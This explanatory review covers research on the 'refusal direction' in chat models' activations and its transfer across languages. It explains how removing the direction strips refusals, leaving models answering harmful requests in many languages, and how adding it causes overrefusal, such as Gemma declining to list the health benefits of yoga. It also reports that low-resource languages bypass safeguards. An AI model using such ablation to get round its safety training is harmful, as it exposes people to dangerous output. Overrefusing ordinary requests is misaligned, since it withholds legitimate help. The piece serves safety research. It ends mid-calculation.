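# The refusal direction across languages, and steering as a way to carry safety from English to other languages

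## What a refusal direction is and how it is measured

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline requests for help with things like fraud, malware and weapons. Much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes from a prompt and uses to produce its answer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the refusal direction points from the average for harmless prompts to the average for harmful prompts that the model refuses. The model mostly stops refusing if researchers remove the activations' component along this direction, and starts to refuse even harmless requests if they increase it. Steering means changing activations in this way while the model runs, without changing its weights.

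Most work on the refusal direction starts from English prompts. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed an English-derived vector from models answering harmful prompts in other languages, and refusal broke down in those languages too. However, a model that refuses harmful prompts in English does not necessarily refuse them in every other language. The table gives compliance rates (the percentage of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse) for three of their models before any intervention.

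| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all harmful requests in English and Spanish, but complied with at least a quarter in Japanese and Korean and more than four in five in Yoruba, a West African language. One English vector can turn off refusal in many languages, but in some of them the model often fails to refuse even without that intervention. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" for a given model if the model refuses reliably in it, so Yoruba is not safety-aligned for Llama or Qwen. Whether the English vector could increase refusal in such languages depends on what it controls. Testing this also depends on how well refusal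 can be measured in languages the researchers may not speak.

### How researchers find the direction

The models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it twice: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on the result. Write x for the stream at one token when a layer begins. Then

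x̃ = x + Attention(x at this token and all earlier ones)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

and from the vector that leaves the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The blocks add and do not overwrite, so whatever one layer writes along some direction stays there for later layers to read, unless a later block cancels it. The value of the stream at one layer and one token is an activation.

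Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, supplied the English starting point. They began with two sets of 128 prompts. The harmful set came from collections that safety researchers use to test models, and asks for things like a phishing scheme or a virus; the harmless set came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. At those tokens the model has read the whole request and has written nothing yet. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations there, averaged them over each set, and subtracted:

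r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The vector r is the difference-in-means. Averaging cancels differences among prompts within a set and keeps the difference between the sets. The length of r matters as well as its direction, because the length is the distance between the two means.

There is one such vector for every layer and every token position after the instruction, so a model with 32 layers and five of these tokens yields 160 candidates. Subtraction alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses, because the two sets of prompts also differ in subject and tone, and the difference of means includes those differences too. Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among the candidates by their causal effect on 32 further prompts of each kind. To avoid generating full answers, they measured refusal from the first token of the reply. Each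 model opens its refusals in a few stock ways ("I cannot", "As an AI"), so they summed the probabilities of those opening tokens to get P and took the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A value above zero means the model is more likely than not to start a refusal.

The selected direction is the candidate whose removal lowers this score the most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding it must raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Removing it must hardly change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts (the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, must be below 0.1). It must also come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output may encode little more than the word "I". The selected direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, at the fifth-last token, and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen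 72B, at the last token. Different selection rules could pick a different vector as the same model's refusal direction. Wang and colleagues, for example, allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.2.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure in each of their languages, they first dropped harmful prompts whose score was negative, so that the activations would reflect refusal. But in a language like Yoruba, where a model refuses little, this means the direction is computed from only the minority of harmful prompts that the model still refused.

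### Removal and addition as tests of cause

Both of the operations in that contest are simple geometry. They serve here as laboratory tests of what makes a model refuse. Let u be the unit vector along r, that is, r divided by its length. The dot product uᵀx gives the projection of an activation x, the length of its component along u. Ablation removes that component, and addition puts in a multiple a of r:

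ablation: x′ = x − u(uᵀx)

addition: x′ = x + a r

In a simplified example with two-dimensional activations, the mean is (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation (5, 5) has projection 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation moves it to (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), where the projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A harmless prompt with activation (2, 0) has projection 1.2. Adding r once (a = 1) moves it to (5, 4), where the projection is 6.2, close to the harmful mean's 6.4. Both operations leave the part of the activation at right angles to u unchanged, and that part holds everything else the model has computed about the prompt.

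In the example, the harmless mean has a projection of 1.4, and ablation sets the projection to zero. Ablation therefore does not quite move a harmful prompt to where harmless ones lie, and it shifts harmless prompts too. The same is true in real models, and the limit on KL divergence guards against directions for which this shift does damage.

Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token, so that no later layer could write the component back. They added r at every token too, but only in the layer it came from. Wang and colleagues did the same, but multiplied the added vector by a factor between 0 and 1.

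### What "necessary and sufficient" meant

Arditi and colleagues ran these tests on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused nearly all of these requests without intervention, but ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models start refusing instructions from a set of 100 harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous.

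On this evidence, Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in that removing the component largely eliminates refusal, and sufficient in that adding the vector causes refusal even when nothing in the request calls for it. These interventions support a stronger claim than a correlation would, but they don't rule out other directions with the same effect, and later studies have reported some. They also don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and they present the work as an existence proof more than a study of how best to extract the vector.

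The strength of the effect also varies between models. On the validation prompts, adding the vector to Llama-3 8B brought the average log-odds of a refusal opening on harmless requests to 7.7, which is near certainty. For Llama-3 70B the figure was 0.13, which is about even odds and just above the threshold. With 100 prompts per test, the standard error of a refusal rate can reach five percentage points, which is enough to hide small differences between models but not the large ones that support the claim.

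### The gap between languages

Researchers knew that refusal could fail outside English before anyone had isolated a direction for it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, while prompts in higher-resource languages succeeded much less often. The same paper reports that Deng and colleagues (2024) found harmful output about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to attack the model. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested ChatGPT, PaLM-2, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, and found all four less safe in other languages than in English.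 Bengali, Hindi and Japanese had the worst results, and the paper describes all three as very low-resource in the models' training data. Few people would describe Japanese that way today, and the studies differ in which languages they count as low-resource.

Those models are long out of date, and results for newer ones are less uniform. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Each configuration is a model at one setting of its sampling randomness. Unsafe rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok ones, were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. The Grok configurations gave unsafe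 answers to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found a much larger gap with a different measure. Migone tested ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages and counted only prompts that a model had answered safely in English. Depending on the model, 21.9% to 44.4% of these prompts received unsafe answers when translated. Counting only these prompts excludes requests that a model would have answered even in English. It also means that the measure includes failures that occur only outside English but not those that occur only in English, so it would miss a pattern like Grok's, and some of the rate may be variation between runs. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone conditioned on English in a different way, using the same responses.

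Developers' own figures look far better but cover easier cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests through the programming interface, and 99.53% in the consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Both figures pool Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, with no breakdown by language, so any gap between the languages is hidden. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, an outside summary of its system card, lists 97.84% harmless responses and minimal differences across the same seven languages. All seven have tens of millions of speakers or more and plenty of written text, and the figures give no evidence either way about a language like Yoruba.

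### Deciding whether a model refused

Every number so far depends on a person, or more often a program, deciding which answers are refusals. This is difficult even in English. Arditi and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. A text search looked for a dozen stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, judged whether the answer was safe. The two scores can disagree. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, a Llama model without its refusal direction offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round, which counts as neither a refusal nor harmful. A Qwen model began with "I cannot" but then outlined a break-in.

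A list of English refusal phrases can't detect refusals in Thai. To search for directions, Wang and colleagues identified, for each model and language, the tokens that tend to begin replies to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones, such as "Ich" in German or "我" in Chinese. To count refusals, they translated prompts and answers back into English and passed them to WildGuard, another classifier. *The Language Barrier* (2024), by Shen and colleagues, had used a similar method on GPT-4, with one model translating the prompts from English and the answers back into English.

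Translation can go wrong in either direction. A harmful prompt may lose its harmful meaning when translated from English, in which case answering it is not a safety failure. To check for this, Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored their similarity in meaning to the originals on a scale that runs to 100. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. They consider the Yoruba score good enough, but it is the lowest of the eleven they list, and Yoruba also has by far the highest compliance rates. Bad translation may therefore explain part of the 82.9% compliance rate, though probably not most of it, since Gemma refused over 40% of the same Yoruba prompts and Llama only 17%. Zhang and colleagues found, consistent with this, that overall translation quality in their own data explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt was in a given language,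 though severe mistranslations did produce some of the extreme cases. The problem is more serious in Migone's data, where the ordering of languages from safest to least safe is confounded with degenerate translations, although the differences between models in that ordering remained under every control.

If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, so does gibberish, and a model looks more dangerous than it is in languages it handles poorly. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to malicious prompts in low-resource languages were more often harmful and also less often relevant to the request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed options instead of using free-form answers. This separates what the model prefers from how well it can write, but it doesn't show what the model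 would have told a user. A model can also look safer than it is if it fails to understand a request and its reply is counted as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok family, because it might have explained the odd result for English, and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses. Correcting for it changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

The judge also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade every response, and two human evaluators checked 300 of them. The evaluators and the model agreed on whether a response was safe in 93.2% to 96.6% of cases. That agreement is good, but the 3.4% to 6.8% disagreement is about as large as the unsafe rate of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations, so a difference of a point or two between languages in those families is not very reliable. Native speakers took part in the checks for Chinese, Thai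 and Bengali, while evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of models as judges in 28 languages, which found that they perform poorly on harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. They should do better on open requests for malware.

A model may also refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Arditi and colleagues could not observe this variation because they always took the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that responses varied more in low-resource languages, with more prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. A single answer is therefore least informative in these languages, where the gap matters most.

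The choice of prompts would remain a problem even with better translation and better judges. PolyRefuse, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, consists of English prompts translated with Google Translate, and much other multilingual safety data was made in a similar way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated prompts with versions adapted to the local culture, and the adapted ones exposed failures in leading open models that the translations missed. A harmful request written by a Yoruba speaker may look quite different from a translated line of AdvBench, and the compliance rates in the table don't measure how the models would respond to it.

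## The case that all safety-trained languages share one refusal direction

Wang and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, argue that models don't learn a separate refusal mechanism for each language. If refusal in German depended on one direction and refusal in Korean on another, a vector computed from English prompts would do little in either language. They tested two hypotheses. The English-centric hypothesis is that a refusal vector from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. The universal hypothesis is that vectors from different languages are roughly equivalent, so a Thai vector should affect Russian or English prompts much as the English vector does.

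In their introduction, they state the universal hypothesis for every language within a model's abilities, but in their conclusion they limit it to safety-aligned languages, because vectors from Yoruba transferred poorly. Their evidence could therefore support at most the claim that a model refuses through the same direction in every language where it refuses reliably, whatever the language's family or script. That claim would be false if, for example, a model that refused reliably in both German and Korean kept refusing in Korean after researchers removed the German vector.

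### How PolyRefuse compares languages

To test this, Wang and colleagues used PolyRefuse, which has the same harmful and harmless prompts in English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. These languages cover seven language families and seven writing systems. The English prompts are the ones Arditi and colleagues used, and the other 13 versions come from Google Translate. For each language, Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the candidate vectors, and validation sets of 32 to choose among them. The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language, enough to keep the standard error of a compliance rate to about two percentage points.

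The selection procedure picks the vector that most reduces refusal in the language it came from. Performance in other languages doesn't affect the choice, so transfer, where it occurs, is more convincing evidence of a shared direction.

The choice of training prompts somewhat favours the universality result. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts with negative refusal scores, so each language's harmful average comes from prompts that the model was already inclined to refuse. Vectors computed from all harmful prompts might have differed more between languages. The remaining prompts may also be unusual. If a model recognises only the bluntest Korean requests as harmful, or only those with English loanwords, the Korean vector comes from the prompts that the model processes most like English.

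The filter matters more in languages where the baseline compliance rate is higher. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 3.5% in German, so the filter probably removed few German prompts. It complied with 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, where the filter must have removed many more. The test prompts evidently didn't go through the same filter, or Llama couldn't have complied with so many in Yoruba. The experiments therefore test whether a vector derived from refused prompts in one language controls refusal of harmful prompts in another, whether or not the model would normally refuse them.

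### Removing refusal with an English vector

Wang and colleagues first ablated the English vector in models of several sizes from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Compliance with harmful prompts rose sharply in every safety-aligned language, even in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused well in most languages before. Compliance also rose in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B went from 57% to 87%, so it stopped refusing about 70% of the Yoruba prompts it had previously refused. These results support the English-centric hypothesis, because a vector computed only from English text was enough to disable refusal in languages as different from English as Arabic, Thai and Korean.

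Lost refusals would be weak evidence if ablation damaged the model, since nonsense also counts as compliance. The same researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B in English and found that ablating the refusal vector cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0, so damage doesn't explain the drop in refusals. They also ablated two other difference-in-means vectors, taken from different layers and tokens. Both lowered the MMLU score to about 66. One left the refusal rate at 100%. The other lowered it to 55% but also cut the score on a set of hard science questions from 52.4 to 32.8, so damage may account for some of those lost refusals. The test covered only English, however, and the same ablation might do more harm to a model's weaker languages.

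A model can also comply with a harmful request but give a harmless answer. Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for a social media campaign to shame overweight people, and it refused in each language they show. With the English vector ablated, it produced a campaign in all of them. The Spanish version mocked its targets as requested, but the Korean version encouraged people to feel good about their bodies, and the Japanese one had the slogan "Love Your Shape". The researchers call the Korean answer a "shallow jailbreak" and report that such answers make up a fairly small share of the total. Compliance rates after ablation therefore overstate the harmful content somewhat, but they still measure the loss of refusal, which is what the hypotheses are about.

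### Vectors from other languages

To test whether the refusal direction is universal, Wang and colleagues computed refusal vectors from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Refusal fell sharply in all the safety-aligned languages, with compliance near or above 90% whichever vector they removed. Removing any of the three vectors raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance on Yoruba prompts to over 90%, compared with 87% for the English vector, so English was no better a source than the others.

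They later repeated the experiment with vectors from Japanese, Korean, Russian and Yoruba. For each non-English source language, the table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered in that language before any intervention, and how well the vectors transferred.

| Source of the vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Transfer to other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
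| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 | strong |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 | strong |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 | strong |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 | strong |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 | strong |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 | strong |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 | weak, better on Gemma |

A language doesn't have to be very well aligned to supply a refusal vector that works in other languages. Wang and colleagues set no exact threshold for calling a language safety-aligned, but they highlight compliance rates above 10% as a sign of vulnerability. German, Chinese and Thai all exceed that rate in Qwen2.5-7B, and their vectors still transferred. The Korean vector also transferred in Llama, although Llama complied with more than a quarter of harmful Korean prompts. The universality claim is therefore broader than its wording suggests, since "safety-aligned" has to include languages in which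 the model fairly often fails to refuse harmful prompts.

The results don't settle whether English has a special role inside the model. The ablation experiments show that the source languages are interchangeable. This could be because the model's representation of refusal belongs to no language in particular, or because the model converts prompts into something like English before refusing. In the second case, a vector computed from Thai prompts would in effect be an English vector, and it would transfer just as well.

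### Adding refusal

Ablation shows that refusal in one language depends on a component found in another, and adding that component tests whether it is enough to produce refusal. Wang and colleagues added vectors from English, German and Thai to the activations of the same three models, and compliance with harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in most languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the English vector reduced compliance to 0% in most languages. The German and Thai vectors had similar effects.

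Yoruba was again the exception. The English vector reduced Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. Some compliance remained with all three vectors, and the amount varied between models. Wang and colleagues conclude that vectors can do little to create or suppress refusal in languages without any safety alignment. That seems too strong for Gemma, where the English vector shifted Yoruba compliance by about 30 percentage points in either direction, though it did not control refusal as fully as it did in German or Thai.

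These tests used only harmful prompts. A vector that made a model refuse everything would also reduce compliance to zero, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the English vector makes models refuse harmless requests. The addition results are therefore good evidence about what produces refusal across languages, but not about whether the vector would make a usable safeguard.

### Parallel directions

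Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by geometry: the refusal vectors of different languages point in nearly the same direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors usually score close to 0, so even a moderate value is unlikely to arise by chance.

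Wang and colleagues took the refusal vector of a source language, such as German, from one layer and one token position. They compared it with the difference-in-means vectors of a target language, such as Korean, at every layer and every token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They repeated this for other pairs of languages and plotted the similarities as heatmaps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so each pair gives 160 comparisons. In that model, similarity was high across languages and peaked around layer 12, near where the source vectors came from. The peak was around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Agreement concentrated in particular layers is more informative than agreement everywhere would be, because it suggests that the model computes similar information at a similar stage for each language.

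Two languages can have parallel refusal directions even if the model represents the languages quite differently. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean cancels everything the two sets of prompts share, including their language. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the English means were (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, which gave r = (3, 4). Suppose the means in another language are (8.5, 0) and (7, −2). These points are far from the English ones, but their difference is (1.5, 2), which is half as long as (3, 4) and parallel to it, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1.

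The example also shows why parallel directions don't guarantee equally reliable refusal, since the second language's harmful and harmless prompts are only half as far apart along the shared direction. Using silhouette scores, Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English in the models they studied.

How parallel the vectors have to be can be worked out if refusal depends on one direction in the target language. Let u be the unit vector along that direction and v the unit vector from the source language, with cosine similarity c. An activation with a refusal component of length s contains s u. Ablating v leaves

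s(u − c v)

and the projection of this on u is s(1 − c²). With c = 0.9, only 19% of the refusal component remains. With c = 0.5, 75% remains, and the model might well continue to refuse. Addition is more forgiving at such values. Adding a vector of length d along v raises the projection on u by d c, which is still half of the full effect when c = 0.5, and a larger d can make up the rest. A vector that both removes and produces refusal in another language is therefore likely to be fairly close to that language's own refusal direction, as long as refusal there really does depend on one direction.

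The similarity between the vectors in the heatmaps is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than the interventions are. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same prompts, so in every language its harmful prompts are about crimes and abuse and its harmless prompts are everyday instructions. The difference of means reflects this difference in subject as well as refusal. If a model represents fraud and hacking similarly across languages, the vectors would be partly parallel even if it refused by a different mechanism in each language. However, ablating a vector that represented only subject matter would be unlikely to remove refusal so completely.

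In a separate study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured this similarity in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. They paired each of 100 malicious prompts with a closely matched benign one, which should reduce differences in subject, and translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the difference-in-means vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and an Indian language, and 0.95 between two Indian languages.

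The vector is calculated much like the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, but Kompella and Mahajan interpret it as a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They found that it is almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies an actual refusal, but steering along it still made the model refuse more often. Their measurement confirms that languages can share a direction that affects refusal, but doesn't show whether the shared part is refusal itself or something earlier in the computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model has to identify a request as harmful before it refuses, and that their analysis starts only at the layer where refusal appears.

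### Why shared concepts would produce a shared direction

If a model handles meaning in a form that its languages share, refusal directions taken from its middle layers should be parallel whichever language the prompts are in. On this account, the early layers turn words into concepts, the middle layers work with those concepts, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Safety training would teach the middle layers to respond to the concept of a harmful request. That response would carry over to any language whose prompts activate the concept, even if the training examples were mostly in English.

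Measurements in Sarvam-30B are consistent with a shared refusal direction. Kompella and Mahajan trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to identify which of six languages a prompt was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. The harmfulness directions for different languages were closely aligned at layer 11, where the prompt's language was hard to identify.

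Research on other concepts also suggests that languages share representations inside a model. Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" and found that the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in different languages. These features triggered a shared concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The amount of shared circuitry increased with model size.

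Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) ran a closer parallel to the refusal experiments in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They computed a vector for negation by subtracting the mean activation on positive sentences from the mean on negated ones. Each negated sentence had a positive partner with the same words and structure, which avoids the difference in subject matter that complicates PolyRefuse. They then added or subtracted the vector while six open models translated sentences. Vectors from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese could each add or remove negation in the other languages, with average success rates of roughly 80% to 95% depending on the model. Random directions typically had no effect. Cosine similarity between the languages' vectors ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 after the researchers removed a few very large dimensions that distort the measure in Gemma models.

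Negation makes it more plausible that refusal transfers across languages, but models learn the two differently. Every language has negation, and it appears constantly in ordinary text, whereas refusal of harmful requests comes mostly from later training, which may include few or no examples in a given language. Shared concepts would help only if the model processes a request in that language well enough to represent it as harmful.

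The evidence is less clear on whether the shared representation is English. Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B reasons mostly in English script before it answers in an Indian language, and that by layer 9 its activations already pointed to English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". This suggests a hidden English stage. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which varied the proportion of English in the training data, found that shared representations form even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. Languages can therefore share representations without English, though English may be the common medium in some models because it dominates their training data.

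### The same result in a diffusion model

All the models that Wang and colleagues tested write one token at a time, and each token can draw only on the text before it. LLaDA, by contrast, is a masked diffusion model. It starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over a series of steps, and every token can draw on the whole text. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal direction in the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA, which was trained mainly on English, Chinese and code.

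They used the same difference-in-means method with 128 prompts of each kind and also kept only harmful prompts that the model refused. They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer, token and step. To test transfer, they applied the English vector to Chinese translations of 100 harmful prompts and applied a vector computed from Chinese prompts to the English originals.

Without intervention, LLaDA refused between 86% and 97% of the prompts, judged by a search for stock refusal phrases. Removing the English vector reduced refusals of Chinese prompts to 1%, and removing the Chinese vector reduced refusals of English prompts to 3%. The phrase list that Shnaidman and colleagues publish is in English, so the classifier Llama Guard 2 may be a better guide for Chinese. It rated at least 99% of answers safe before the intervention. With the other language's vector removed, it rated 31% of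 answers to Chinese prompts and 9% of answers to English prompts as safe. Removing the English vector left 16% of answers to English prompts safe, so removing the Chinese vector worked at least as well on English, though with 100 prompts the difference could be chance.

Results from LLaDA also give some reason to doubt that the shared representation has to be closest to English. Shnaidman and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which token each layer would predict. Even when the prompt was in English, the middle layers often predicted tokens in Chinese script, and the predictions returned to English near the last layer. This shows only what the activations resemble, not that the model needs a Chinese stage to refuse, but it suggests that the language closest to the shared representation varies from model to model.

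The English vector from LLaDA had no measurable effect on Llama-3-8B, a conventional model. This is unsurprising, because separately trained models need not represent the same concept along the same direction. In this research, universality means that languages share a direction within one model. The LLaDA result extends the finding to a different kind of model, but only for two languages, both with plenty of training data.

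### Where the evidence runs out

Wang and colleagues caution that transfer may depend on how much text in each language was in a model's pretraining data, and that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. They also tested no defences, so their experiments show that one vector can change refusal in many languages, but not that a developer could use it to close the gap in refusal between those languages.

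PolyRefuse is a limited test of languages with sparse data. Wang and colleagues describe Polish, Thai and Yoruba as medium- or low-resource, but Ivanova (2026) points out that only Yoruba is clearly low-resource, and adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the dataset in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* Yoruba also has the highest compliance rates and the lowest translation score, and it is impossible to tell from one language which of these properties explains the weak transfer.

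The Yoruba vectors have another problem besides the small number of refused prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token that marked a refusal of a Yoruba prompt was the English "I", while Qwen and Gemma used Yoruba pronouns. Llama therefore seems to refuse Yoruba requests in English when it refuses them at all, so a vector from those prompts may be a poor guide to how a model would refuse in Yoruba after proper safety training.

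Gemma refused more Yoruba prompts than the other two models, and its Yoruba vector transferred better, which hints that safety alignment matters. But Gemma may also simply understand Yoruba better. The source languages also leave a wide gap between Korean in Llama, with 29.2% compliance and strong transfer, and Yoruba in Gemma, with 56.6% compliance and weaker transfer. The experiments can't show whether transfer declines gradually across that range or fails at some point within it.

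## The case that the sharing stops at languages safety training barely reached

Every language whose vector transferred well in PolyRefuse has plenty of written text, and the models refused most harmful prompts in it. On the opposing view, that is why the sharing occurred. A model that has seen enough German learns to represent a German request much like its English equivalent, so safety training in English carries over. But if it has seen very little Bashkir or Twi, it may never form a comparable representation of a harmful request in those languages, in which case the safety training would not carry over.

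If the sharing stops at languages that safety training barely reached, refusal vectors computed in those languages should have little effect in others, and harmful prompts in those languages should barely shift activations along the English refusal direction. Ivanova tested the first prediction, and Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested the second in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. None of them could observe how much safety training a language had received. Ivanova infers it from refusal rates, and Oppong and colleagues assume that open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have had no explicit safety training in African languages.

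### Which languages can supply a vector

The three languages Ivanova added to PolyRefuse are related to larger ones. Belarusian is close to Russian, Tajik is a form of Persian written in Cyrillic, and Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with many Russian loanwords. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Polish is in class 4, Thai and Belarusian are in class 3, Yoruba is in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. The classes don't follow the number of speakers, since Yoruba is in a lower class than Belarusian but has 47 million native speakers to Belarusian's roughly 5 million.

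Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova then computed a refusal vector from each language except Yoruba and ablated each vector while the model answered harmful prompts in those four languages. The table gives the compliance rates in percent.

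| Vector removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing either the English or the Belarusian vector almost eliminated refusal in both languages. Removing the English vector also raised the share of Belarusian answers with harmful content from 16% to 91%. But removing the Bashkir vector barely changed refusal in English. Removing the Tajik vector had a larger effect, though the model still refused two-thirds of the English prompts.

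Belarusian is a low-resource language that still supplies a good vector. Its closeness to Russian may help, because a model that has learned Russian well can probably understand much Belarusian. Like Korean in Llama, Belarusian shows that moderately weak alignment doesn't prevent transfer, but its compliance rate is too low to help locate where transfer fails.

### Correcting for a high starting point

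The last two columns of the table are hard to read as they stand. A compliance rate of 88.6% in Bashkir looks like a successful attack, but the model already complied with 87.9% of those prompts. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible. With rates written as fractions,

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The denominator is the refusal rate before the intervention, so Δ is the net share of refusals that ablation removed. For the English vector in Belarusian,

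Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 ≈ 1.00

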